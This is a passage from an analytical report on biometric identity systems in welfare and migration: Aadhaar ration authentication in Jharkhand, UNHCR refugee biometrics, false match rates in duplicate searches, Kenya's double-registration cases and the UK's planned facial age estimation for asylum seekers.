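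UIDAI responded to all such figures by saying that a failed authentication did not mean a refused benefit, because organisations using Aadhaar were legally required to offer another way to prove identity. The Court accepted this and insisted that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because of a failed match, but it would not strike down the scheme on what it called "the unproven plea of exclusion of some". It also reasoned that ending Aadhaar would harm 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries. The petitioners had weakened their case by adopting the 0.232 per cent figure, which they converted into 2.76 million people.

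Finding out whether failed matches lead to lost benefits requires checking what people received, because these rates don't measure that.

### Jharkhand's ration shops

India's Public Distribution System sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Shop dealers have long diverted some of the grain to the open market, where it sells for much more. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check at each purchase.

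For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) arranged with the state government to randomise the order of the rollout. They drew ten districts at random from 17 that together had 15.1 million beneficiaries. Within the ten, 87 sub-districts received the fingerprint devices first and 45 received them later. The researchers surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries up to four times. They measured leakage as the difference between what government records showed had been sent to the shops and what beneficiaries said they had received. Officials followed the design closely: 91 per cent of households in the early areas reported that their shop was authenticating purchases, against 6 per cent in the later ones.

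In the later areas, which did not yet have the devices, leakage was 20 per cent of the value sent. About 15 per cent of beneficiaries received nothing in a given month. At most 3 per cent were "ghosts", people who existed only on paper, and most of the rest were real people who said they had been unable to collect. Identity fraud, which fingerprints are best suited to prevent, was therefore a small part of the problem. The other 85 per cent received something without biometric checks, which casts doubt on the Court's view that nearly all beneficiaries would suffer without Aadhaar.

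Authentication by itself did not reduce leakage or government spending. The average value people received barely changed, but the cost of collecting it rose by 17 per cent, partly because wasted trips to the shop doubled. The share of beneficiaries who received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people, though this estimate is statistically weak (p between 0.05 and 0.1).

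The harm fell mainly on the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began. Their chance of receiving no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all households, that is 2.3 points, which can account for almost the entire increase. After the dealer entered a ration card number, the device listed only household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. If nobody's number was linked, there was no fingerprint to compare. Most of the measured exclusion therefore came from the linking requirement rather than from false non-matches, and a better matching algorithm would have done little to reduce it. The unlinked households tended to be poorer and less educated than the others.

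False non-matches may instead explain many of the wasted trips. After three failed attempts, a beneficiary could ask for a one-time password by text message, but this did not help anyone without a registered phone. There was no effective manual override.

Muralidharan and colleagues found no worse effects where the phone signal was weak. This may be because the state set 15 per cent of shops to an offline mode, in which the device stored the fingerprint without checking it on the spot, so nobody could fail a match at those shops.

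### When the state began to deduct unsold grain

In July 2017 Jharkhand introduced a second reform, called reconciliation. Until then the state had sent each shop enough grain for all its registered beneficiaries every month, however much the dealer had sold. After the reform, it used the devices' records to calculate how much grain a dealer should still have in stock, and deducted that amount from the next delivery.

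Dealers had to account for stock going back to the day they first used a device, which was 11 months of records in the early areas and two in the later ones. Much of this grain may already have been stolen or spoiled. In the first month of reconciliation, the value of grain sent to the early areas fell by 37 per cent, and 34 per cent of that reduction came out of what beneficiaries received. In the later areas, the figures were 19 per cent and 22 per cent. The rest of the reduction was lower leakage. An estimated 1.7 million additional people received nothing that month. The state suspended the policy after four months, following complaints from dealers and beneficiaries.

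Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point, about 0.3 million because of authentication and 1.2 to 1.7 million because of reconciliation. The abstract of the journal version, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), gives the same total. Most people therefore lost their rations because the shop had received less grain, which a perfect fingerprint match could not have prevented. Beneficiaries also confirmed by fingerprint that they had received more grain than they really had, which the device could not detect because it checked only their identity.

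Economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi agree with the results on authentication, which match the "pain without gain" that Drèze and Khera had found in an earlier survey of 890 households, but they dispute the claim that corruption fell. They point out that reconciliation was not randomised, although public summaries of the study gave the impression that all its evidence was experimental. The policy also collapsed within four months. They describe the fall in leakage as a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had diverted earlier. This objection is strong because leakage is defined as the gap between grain sent and grain received. A dealer who hands out old stock reduces the measured gap, even if he intends to start stealing again once that stock runs out.

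Drèze and colleagues also explain how reconciliation can leave people without food when their fingerprints fail to match. In their example, a widow's rough fingerprints never work, but the dealer gives her rice anyway because he loses nothing by it. Under reconciliation, any rice he gives out without a recorded transaction is deducted from his next delivery, so he stops making this informal exception, even though nobody decided to abolish it.

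In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accept that they should have said which results were experimental, but they defend the finding. Leakage was steady before July 2017 and fell abruptly when reconciliation began. It did not fall in this way for sugar, salt and kerosene, which reconciliation did not cover. The amount of grain sent also fell further in areas where dealers had longer records, and those areas had been chosen at random. This is good evidence that reconciliation caused the drop, though Muralidharan and colleagues concede that only further monitoring could show whether the drop would have lasted.

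The two sides also disagree about whether the harm was avoidable. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if every dealer had started with a clean slate, leakage would have fallen by 13.4 per cent of the value sent, with no loss to beneficiaries on average. They base this on the random difference in the length of dealers' records. Drèze and colleagues call the estimate very speculative. The randomisation makes the comparison more credible than they allow, but no dealer in the study had a clean slate, so the estimate is still an extrapolation.

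The view that implementation matters is supported by an earlier programme in Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric smartcards for welfare payments over several years and let staff override failed matches. Leakage fell, and beneficiaries were better off. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the contrast with Jharkhand more to political priorities than to technology, because Andhra Pradesh's government wanted to improve people's experience of the service, while Jharkhand's wanted to save money. Drèze and colleagues conclude instead that smartcards would be simpler and more reliable, and that reconciliation needs complete sales records rather than Aadhaar.

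Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no linked Aadhaar number, calling them fake. Drèze and colleagues cite the study's own survey data as evidence that most of these cards belonged to real households. People with cancelled cards would be missing from the shop's authentication statistics.

### Recent evidence from Nagaland

In January 2024, Ngullie interviewed 50 people in Kohima, in the north-eastern state of Nagaland, for *Biometric Governance and Human Rights* (2025). She chose groups likely to have trouble: people aged 80 and over, widows, people with disabilities, manual labourers and migrants. One ration dealer told her that 50 to 60 of his 351 beneficiaries, or 14 to 17 per cent, had difficulty with fingerprint detection. That is more than twice UIDAI's national rate, but "difficulty" may include people who succeeded on a later try, and one shop's figure cannot be generalised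 to the whole state.

The interviews are more useful for identifying causes. People described waiting all day because of power cuts, and children who were sent to collect the rice but whose fingerprints did not work. One man with an intellectual disability needed several attempts because his fingers sweated. But some people who could not read or write preferred the scanner because the alternative was a signature, so an exception procedure that required signing would have excluded them.

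The dealer preferred signatures. He could not report that all his deliveries were biometrically verified, and the state used that report to set his next allocation. Drèze and colleagues described the same incentive in Jharkhand.

Gaps in enrolment excluded many more people than failures at the scanner did. The state's food directorate estimated in February 2024 that insufficient Aadhaar enrolment had excluded more than 100,000 people from rations, with elderly people and minors affected most. Enrolment may also become harder for people without papers. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reported in July 2025 that UIDAI was tightening document checks on adults to restrict Aadhaar to Indian citizens, although it was originally a proof of identity, not citizenship. This restriction would affect stateless people far more than scanner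 errors would.

The same article reported that members of parliament from several parties had warned that failed scans were blocking access to rations and paid work. A month later, a member asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology whether anyone had surveyed how often genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because verification failed. The ministry cited no survey in its answer. It listed alternatives, including face recognition for people with worn fingerprints, and restated the legal duty not to deny service.

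### UNHCR's system for refugees

UNHCR began using biometrics in 2002, when it scanned the irises of Afghan refugees in Pakistan so that each person collected a cash grant only once. Its main tool since 2015 has been the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS). According to UNHCR's Haberkorn, BIMS records ten fingerprints, both irises and a face photograph for people aged five and over, and held almost 12 million records when he wrote. Staff mainly printed the photographs on documents. Haberkorn and Jefferies (2023) explain that the records go into one central database, which a separate distribution tool uses to verify people who come for assistance or are being considered for resettlement.

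Recording both fingerprints and irises should help many people whose fingers are worn, if the desk where they collect aid has an iris scanner. It is unclear how many, because neither of these accounts gives a failure-to-enrol rate, an FNMR or an FMR for refugees. An agency that plans to rely on BIMS should ask UNHCR for those rates by age group and country.

Face recognition is likely to become more important. UNHCR lost much of its funding in 2025 and has fewer staff to register people, so it wants to do more online. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* reports plans that UNHCR presented at a 2026 workshop in Copenhagen, including periodic remote checks of families by face and printed cards that store face data in a QR code. A phone could compare that data with the face of the person holding the card without connecting to a central database, which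 would remove one of the causes of failure found in India.

A QR code can hold only 2,000 to 3,000 usable bytes, and part of that must go to a digital signature and other data, which leaves about 1,000 bytes for the face. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, the input size for some popular face recognition software, takes up 37,632 bytes, so it has to be compressed nearly forty-fold. At that size, software can no longer reliably detect whether the image is a forgery or a blend of two faces, so those checks have to be done at enrolment.

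Innovatrics, a face recognition company that co-sponsored the workshop, tested how compression affected one of its own algorithms. It set the false match rate without compression at one in a million. Compression raised the false non-match rate from 0.28 per cent to as much as 1.2 per cent on visa photographs, and from 1.66 per cent to as much as 3.61 per cent on ID-card photographs. At the ID-card rates, a programme with 10,000 people would falsely refuse up to 361 of them on a first attempt instead of 166.

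The choice of photographs mattered as much as the compression. Without any compression, the error rate was almost six times as high on ID-card photographs as on visa photographs. Neither set shows how the system would perform on refugees, whom staff may photograph outdoors with whatever camera is available. The published rates also do not show how well the system would recognise a child who enrols at five and presents the same card several years later. Before issuing such cards, UNHCR could photograph a sample of refugees again under field conditions, compare the new pictures with the compressed originals, and report the results separately for children, older people and each registration site.

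## Searching for duplicates and matching people across databases

To stop people from registering twice, an agency has to compare each newcomer with everyone already on the register, which is called one-to-many search. One-to-one verification is not enough, because someone who enrols a second time will not give the number of their first record. Most of the best-known iris recognition systems use one-to-many search, according to *IREX 10*, an ongoing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their uses include border security and the distribution of resources.

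### How false matches accumulate

The simplest search compares the newcomer's template with every template on the register and returns each record whose similarity score reaches the threshold. If the search misses a duplicate, one person can draw two rations, and a false match can leave an entitled newcomer without any.

A newcomer avoids a false match only if all N comparisons are correct. Each comparison with a stranger is correct with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match, which NIST calls the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is therefore

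FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

| Records on the register | FMR of 1 in 1 million | FMR of 1 in 10 million | FMR of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 million | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |

Innovatrics used a false match rate of one in a million in its one-to-one test of compressed photographs. That rate is strict for verification, but in a search of five million records it would almost guarantee at least one false match.

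Even the 4.9 per cent in the table would mean more than 20,000 hours of review, if each false match takes ten minutes to check. A programme that enrols five million people from scratch compares about 12.5 trillion pairs, so an FMR of 1 in 100 million produces about 125,000 false matches. If the formula applies, UIDAI's 0.057 per cent rate of wrongly flagged applicants corresponds to an FMR of about 1 in 150 billion, which is achievable because UIDAI searched with fingerprints and irises together.

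Fingerprint search has also improved. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that, in a NIST test, Idemia's software searched 1.6 million index-finger images. The software missed 0.03 per cent of people who were on file when set so that no more than 0.1 per cent of searches for people not on file returned a false match.

Staff who review possible face matches are a weaker safeguard than they may seem. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) says that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the reviewers are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at a population that is new to them. People may still do better at ruling out a match by spotting a small difference, and at telling twins and siblings apart. Telling relatives apart matters in aid programmes because families register together.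 By Grother's figures, about 0.5 per cent of people in West Africa have an identical twin, and face recognition software often cannot tell the two apart.

Searches also miss real duplicates, particularly among people who first enrolled as children. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched 1.6 million faces for people photographed ten years earlier as young teenagers. It missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men, although some other algorithms missed far fewer.

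### Searches that do not follow the formula

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that the formula fits most search algorithms but not a significant minority. Some algorithms adjust each score according to the rest of the register. Others arrange the templates in a graph or index and compare the newcomer with only some of them. With certain algorithms, the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the register grows, which is good for newcomers but means that nobody can predict the algorithm's search errors from its one-to-one results.

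Deleting a person from one of these faster structures may not be simple, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). An agency should ask about this before buying, because it will eventually need to remove somebody it registered by mistake.

A buyer can test any search algorithm by searching for people known not to be on the register and counting how many searches return somebody. If 300 such searches return nobody, the FPIR is probably below 1 per cent, by the rule for error-free tests given earlier. A small trial is much less useful for estimating the FMR. Two thousand testers form about two million pairs, but even if the pairs were independent, finding no false matches would rule out only an FMR above about 1 in 670,000. A register of five million needs an FMR closer to 1 in 100 million.

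### Why some groups get more false matches

A single false match rate (FMR) averages over everybody, which can be very misleading for face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) provided the main early evidence in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, running 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

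With good application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were more common in women than in men, and in children and elderly people than in middle-aged adults. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

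In NIST's newer search results, the gap in false match rates between groups still varies widely by algorithm. The test uses good, visa-like photographs to search a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. With another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. With a third, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

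The gap between 200 and 19 is partly due to the makeup of the gallery. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has many more chances to produce a false match. If false matches occur only within a group and the formula applies, dividing each group's rate by its size gives the rate per comparison. That rate is about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women with one algorithm, and about 50 times as high for West African women with the other, so the two algorithms are about equally uneven.

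Grother also gives one-to-one rates for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, all at the same threshold. The last column below shows the formula's result for a search of 100 strangers from the person's own group.

| Group | FMR | Chance of a false match among 100 strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 | 39% |
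| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 | 75% |

An agency would use a much stricter threshold for a search. This would lower all three rates, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

To predict false matches for a particular group, NIST replaces the single FMR with a separate rate for each pair of groups. As long as the rates are small,

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for group i is approximately the sum, over all groups j (including i itself), of the false match rate (FMR) between i and j multiplied by the number of people from group j on the register.

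In NIST's worked example, women are 20,000 of the 100,000 people in a gallery, and their false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000, while men's is 1 in 10 million. Searches for women return a false match about 18 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for men, even though women are the minority. A refugee register is at greater risk of false matches than a mixed gallery, because most of the people on it may come from one population. If a camp has 400,000 people on its register and a supplier quotes an FMR of 1 in 100 million, measured on a mixed population, the expected false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.4 per cent. If the FMR among the people in the camp is 50 times the quoted figure, the FPIR rises to 18 per cent.

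Better cameras will not remove these differences. Bad lighting and bad camera angles mainly cause missed matches, because they make two pictures of the same person look less alike. Very low resolution can also cause false matches, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similarity between people's faces, which is present even in pristine photographs.

The similarity score the software gives two faces depends on its training. Developers train a neural network on many photographs of identified people, adjusting it until it produces similar templates for the same person and different templates for different people. If few of the training faces are Somali, the network has few examples from which to learn to distinguish Somali people, and it may give different people similar templates. Pairs of different Somali people then get higher scores, and more pairs reach a threshold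 that the supplier chose using other people's faces.

NIST says that under-representation in training data can shift scores in this way, and that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on Chinese faces, which is consistent with under-representation being a cause, but confirming this for a particular algorithm would require access to its training data.

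NIST advises system owners to set the match threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This makes the system less likely to wrongly flag eligible new applicants as duplicates, but it also misses more real duplicates. Differences between groups are less of a problem for fingerprints and irises, whose false match rates specialists widely consider similar across groups.

### Kenya's correct matches and wrong conclusions

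Kenya's double-registration problem arose from correct matches in a fingerprint search. The Dadaab refugee complex opened near the Somali border in 1991. During severe droughts, many Kenyan Somalis, who are Kenyan citizens, went to the camps and registered as refugees to get food, water and health care. Many were children whose parents or other relatives registered them. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 Kenyan Somalis who had been registered as refugees, two of them before the age of three. After 2007 the registration data included fingerprint images.

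All Kenyans must apply for a national ID card when they turn 18. Officials compare each applicant's personal details and fingerprints with the refugee list and refuse anyone who appears on it. People without the card cannot open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally, and police have detained some of them at checkpoints.

The Elephant, a Kenyan news site, reported on Farrah Budhul Uleh, who got his first Kenyan ID card in 1988. In May 2009, with his family close to starvation, he registered them all at Dadaab. He hid his card and told UNHCR they had fled fighting in Somalia. In October 2023 he applied for a replacement card, and an official told him his ID was no longer valid because his fingerprints were in the refugee database. He appeared before a vetting committee in June 2024 and received a new card in August 2025, 22 months after he applied.

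The fingerprint match was correct because Uleh had registered in both databases. Officials wrongly assumed that anyone on the refugee list could not be Kenyan, an assumption that would hold only if no Kenyan had ever registered as a refugee. Better matching software would have made things worse, since each extra match could have blocked another citizen. A test of the software's accuracy would have counted these matches as successes.

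The 21-year gap between Uleh's Kenyan record and his later refugee record should have prompted a question. A more careful procedure would treat a match as a sign that one of the records is wrong and then find out which.

Checking fingerprints against Kenya's national database at the camp might have prevented some of these registrations, but accounts conflict on whether this happened. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2009 that new refugees' fingerprints were being checked this way, but a UNHCR spokesperson later told The Elephant that there had been no such check. It could have found adults like Uleh but not children, who were too young to have a national ID record.

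In 2021 three people who had been registered twice sued the government, together with Haki na Sheria, a rights organisation in Garissa. They won most of what they asked for. On 21 January 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* that Kenyans do not lose their citizenship by registering as refugees, even if they lied to do so. The court gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already vetted and cleared. For people still waiting, the government had to set up or revive vetting committees within 60 days, begin vetting within six months and report on its progress.

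The court declared only two of the petitioners citizens, and both had clearance letters. It held that it had no power to do the same for people the government had not yet vetted, so they still depended on the process that had failed them. It also rejected the claim that UNHCR had violated the petitioners' rights by passing their data to the government, because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. None of its orders stopped officials from refusing new applicants because of a fingerprint match.

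Human Rights Watch estimates that 40,000 Kenyan Somalis are registered as refugees. Haki na Sheria says the number may be higher, according to Okata's *Stateless at Home*, an April 2026 article for Inter Press Service. Kenya's refugee commissioner told Okata that the government had removed at least 14,000 people from the database since 2019 and was working on the remaining 26,000. According to the petitioners, committees had vetted and cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County alone by the time the case began in 2021. If both figures are right, some people who passed vetting years ago are probably still in the refugee database.

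Haki na Sheria told The Elephant in January 2026 that the government had missed the 60-day deadline for vetting. Small vetting exercises had begun in Dadaab and the Masalani area in October 2025, but there had been none in Wajir, Turkana, Nairobi or Isiolo, where many other affected people live. The organisation had no figures on how many people the government had removed from the database since the ruling. Removal may not be enough to get an ID card. Adan Gure told Okata that he passed vetting in 2020 and that his name had come off the refugee list, but he still had no card.

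### Matching by name, birth date and family

Uleh's refugee card gave his name as Salat Dahir Aden, so only his fingerprints could have linked it to his Kenyan record. But many registers contain no biometrics, so agencies can link them only by comparing names, birth dates and relatives.

Matching software usually begins by standardising spellings. Comparing every record with every other would take too long, so the software sorts records into groups, for example by year of birth, and compares only those within a group. If one register has the wrong year of birth, the software may never compare a person's two records. For each pair it does compare, it scores how well each field agrees, adds up the scores and applies a threshold to decide whether the records match.

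The High Court of Kenya's judgment shows the difficulty with names. It refers to one petitioner as Hamdi Mohamed Muhumed, Hamdi Muhumed Mohamed and Hamdi Muhumed Mohamud. Somalis traditionally use their own name followed by their father's and grandfather's, and this petitioner's father was Muhumed Mohamud Dagane. Software that treats the last word as a surname would give the son three different surnames, none matching his father's.

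One remedy is to match names that differ by only a few letters. Changing one letter turns Mohamed into Mohamud, and changing two turns it into Muhumed. Software that allows two changes would link Mohamed with both, but it would not link Muhumed with Mohamud, because they differ in three letters. Allowing three changes would link those too, but it would also confuse the petitioner's father with his grandfather and match more unrelated people.

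Transliteration produces many spelling differences between records. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so two clerks who write the same name in Latin letters may choose different vowels. Forms that require a surname can also create mismatches for people with a single name, because one clerk may enter the name twice while another adds the father's name.

When people do not know their birthday, officials often estimate the year and enter 1 January. Suppose a register includes 500 people with the same name, whose birth years are spread evenly over 60 years. If their birthdays are accurate and evenly spread through the year, a search for a newcomer with that name and a given birth date will find an average of 500 / (60 × 365), or about 0.02, other people. If half of them are instead recorded as born on 1 January, and so is the newcomer, the search will find an average of 500 × 0.5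 / 60, or about four, other people. It may also miss the newcomer's own earlier record if a different official estimated a different year.

Family links can help separate people who share a name and birth date, but using them requires more records to be correct. Suppose a check requires five entries to agree: the names of the applicant, a parent and a grandparent, and the two relationships between them. If each entry agrees for 90 per cent of genuine applicants, independently of the others, only 59 per cent of them (0.9⁵) will pass.

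A lack of papers can leave these links wrong or missing. One man told Human Rights Watch that he and his wife had no marriage certificate, so his brother registered their two children as his own to get them birth certificates. Software that checked the children's family tree would find their uncle listed as their father and treat their real parentage as a discrepancy. The petitioners in the Kenyan case said the vetting process shut out many people who could not provide their grandparents' ID cards and birth certificates.

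A mistake about one person can also affect their relatives. Two of Uleh's sons had used their parents' ID cards to obtain their own. After officials deactivated their father's card, one son worried that he could no longer use it to apply for a passport.

Kenya could test how well such matching works. If the government has kept the old refugee records of the 14,000 people it has cleared, it has a large set of people known to have been in both databases. An evaluator could run the software on names, birth dates and relatives alone and count how many of these people's records it pairs correctly. The evaluator would need to report results separately for people who gave false names, as Uleh did, because including them would understate how well the software works for people who gave their real names.

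## Estimating age from a face when there is no birth record

When a young person has no reliable record of their date of birth, officials often judge their age by looking at them. Facial age estimation software can do some or all of that job. Websites and shops already use it to keep children away from pornography and alcohol, and the UK plans to use it on asylum seekers who say they are under 18. Mistakes are more serious in asylum cases than in shops, where they inconvenience an adult for a minute, because a child judged to be an adult can be placed in a shared bedroom with adult strangers.

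### How software turns a photograph into an age

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, age estimation software takes an image of a face, converts it into a list of numbers, and passes these to a model that returns an age or a range of ages. Unlike face recognition, it does not compare the face with anybody else's.

Engineers train an age-estimation model on photographs of people whose ages are known, and it learns how people of each age usually look. A 16-year-old who looks like the 19-year-olds in those photographs will get an estimate of about 19.

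The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years, in either direction, between estimated and true age. The Home Office's public guide to the UK plan, *Facial age estimation* (2026), puts the error of even the best systems at about 2.5 years for people aged around 16 to 18.

A model's mean absolute error (MAE) is a poor guide to whom it will class as an adult. Suppose three models each have an MAE of 2 years on 17-year-olds. The first estimates that they are all 15, the second that they are all 19, and the third that half are 15 and half are 19. With a cut-off of 18, the first model classes none of these children as adults, the second classes all of them as adults, and the third classes half of them as adults. A model can also get better at detecting children while its MAE hardly changes. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach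 for Screening Minors* (2025) reports a change in training that reduced the MAE only from 4.18 to 4.07 years, while the score for detecting under-18s rose from 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1.

A more useful figure for a yes-or-no decision is the share of children of a given age whom the system places at or above the cut-off. An operator can reduce that share by treating people as adults only if their estimated age is at or above a "challenge age" set higher than the legal age. Services that must confirm that a customer is over 18 commonly use a challenge age of 25.

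### The UK plan

In the year to March 2026, 6,420 asylum seekers had their age assessed for the first time, according to the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026). Most assessments take place when people arrive. Immigration officers may treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are "significantly over 18". If the officers are less sure, they treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, whose social workers can take several weeks over a full assessment.

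Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that a young person whom officers class as an adult at this first decision goes into adult accommodation and the adult asylum procedure, and may face detention. They also lose safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at their asylum interview. They have no right of appeal and can challenge the decision only through judicial review.

The government argues that accepting an adult as a child also causes harm, because the adult may be placed in a school or care home. In July 2025 the minister for border security presented age estimation as a quick, simple way for officers to test their judgement. The government has dropped its earlier proposals for X-rays and scans, which it considers slower and far more expensive. The Home Office's flow chart begins with the photograph that staff already take of each arrival. Officers would not use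 the software on anyone they already accept as a child, and they would always make the decision themselves.

The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports that the IT company Akhter Computers won the £322,000 contract. The algorithm comes from Cognitec Systems, a face recognition company in Dresden. The Home Office is testing the technology during 2026 and plans to start using it at the border in 2027. As of June 2026, it had not explained exactly how officers would rely on the estimates.

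### The leaked evaluation

In April 2025 Home Office staff wrote an internal report on a test of seven commercial algorithms. The department refused a freedom of information request for it, but Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained a leaked copy. The test used 2.5 million images, mainly photographs of people applying for visas and residence permits. A smaller subset showed asylum seekers, and only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when most age disputes begin.

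The report mainly discusses the best-performing of the seven suppliers, without naming it. The Home Office confirmed to The Independent that Cognitec was one of the seven, but it may not have been the best. The best-performing algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. Its average error for Sub-Saharan African males was twice that for other groups, and its average error for Sub-Saharan African girls was 4.6 years.

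Press reports warned that the software could class a 14-year-old girl as an adult, because adding the average error of 4.6 years to 14 gives 18.6. The average doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so this warning assumes that the software overestimated these girls' ages. That is likely, because it tended to overestimate minors' ages. People from Sub-Saharan Africa made up 36 per cent of those whose age officials assessed in 2025, so the error was largest for a group on which officers would often use the software.

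In the leaked report, one in 20 people aged 17 and a half received an estimate outside the range of 14 to 22.5 years. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the middle of that range, about 55 per cent of these children would be classed as adults with a cut-off of 18, and about 21 per cent with a cut-off of 20. These figures come mostly from photographs of visa and permit applicants, so they probably understate the errors at the border.

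### Why a test on documented people says little

Evaluators can measure a system's error only if they know the person's true age, so they tend to test systems on people with reliable papers. A visa applicant can prepare for a photograph and retake a bad one, while border officers work in a hurry and often photograph people who have just travelled in a small boat. The Home Office's evaluators found that photographs taken at the first encounter were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

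The faces may differ too. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, points out that many of these young people have experienced hunger, illness, trauma and long, dangerous journeys, which can change how old they look (summarised in *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* by EIN, an immigration law news service). The Home Office's evaluators also thought stress appeared to affect accuracy, but they could not separate its effect from that of the poor photographs.

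Even if the cameras and journeys were identical, the people in a test would differ from those assessed in practice. Officers would use the software only on people whose claimed age they doubt, often because those people look older than they say they are. Suppose the software wrongly classes 30 of 100 16-year-olds as adults, and officers doubt the ages of 20 of the 100, including 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. Its error rate would be 30 per cent in a test on all 100 but 75 per cent on the 20 children for whom officers would use it.

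The 500 people with first-encounter photographs are too few to settle the matter. If 36 per cent of them came from Sub-Saharan Africa, that would be 180 people of both sexes and all ages, and far fewer would be girls under 18.

Photographs of undocumented people can provide evidence even when their true age is unknown. If the software estimates a higher age for someone on arrival than it does months later, something about the first photograph or the person's condition raised the estimate. To find out which, staff could photograph new arrivals with both the usual camera and a good one on the same day. The person's condition would be the same in both photographs, so the difference between the estimates would show the effect of the camera.

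### Cognitec's results in the American tests

NIST, the US standards institute, also tests age estimation software on official photographs. Its results for Cognitec's algorithm (NIST, 2026) cover a version the company submitted in April 2026, a year after the leaked evaluation. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind NIST's charts and calculated how often the algorithm estimated 16-year-olds to be 18 or over.

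The share was more than two thirds in photographs that officers took with webcams at US border crossings, and still more than a third in better photographs from interviews at US immigration offices. Lighthouse Reports considers the border photographs closer to UK conditions. NIST publishes these curves only for people aged 16 and 25, but 17-year-olds would probably fare worse than 16-year-olds because they are closer to the cut-off.

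Across all of NIST's image sets, the algorithm classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age. Boys had a higher error rate than girls in border photographs but a lower one in better-quality photographs, so no fixed correction for sex would work in both settings.

NIST's regional results leave out many of the people the UK intends to assess. The East African group covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, but not Eritrea. No group includes any country in the Middle East, which excludes Iran, Iraq and Syria. Afghanistan is included, but its results are pooled with those of India and four other countries. According to The Independent, Eritreans and Sudanese now make the most small-boat crossings to the UK, having overtaken Afghans and Iranians. Ethiopians may be a reasonable stand-in for Eritreans,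 but nobody can check this from the published results.

Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it could not comment on the Home Office project. It said that demographic bias affects every algorithm in NIST's test, that its own bias is low compared with that of similarly accurate algorithms, and that it is diversifying its training and testing data. If its bias is comparatively low, Cognitec may have been a sensible choice among the available suppliers, but that doesn't mean any of them is accurate enough to use at the border.

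The gap between regions may be reducible. *Improving age measurement in low- and middle-income countries through computer vision* (Helleringer) reports a mean absolute error of 4.62 years for women in Senegal, similar to that of models for European or East Asian populations trained on about as much data. This suggests that age is not inherently harder to estimate from African faces. An error of that size would still be far too large for deciding who is 18.

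### Raising the cut-off

A higher challenge age protects more children, but Lighthouse Reports found that it also increases the relative disparity between regions. With a challenge age of 18, Cognitec's algorithm was more than twice as likely to classify a 16-year-old as an adult if they were West African rather than Eastern European. With a challenge age of 24, it was more than 10 times as likely, although it made fewer errors overall.

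An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's average age estimate for 16-year-olds is 18.25 for West Africans and 16.25 for Eastern Europeans, and the estimates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The table shows how many children out of 10,000 in each group the model would class as adults.

| Cut-off | West African | Eastern European | Difference | Ratio |
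|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5,398 | 2,420 | 2,978 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2,420 | 668 | 1,752 | 3.6 |
| 22 | 668 | 107 | 561 | 6.2 |
| 24 | 107 | 10 | 97 | 11 |

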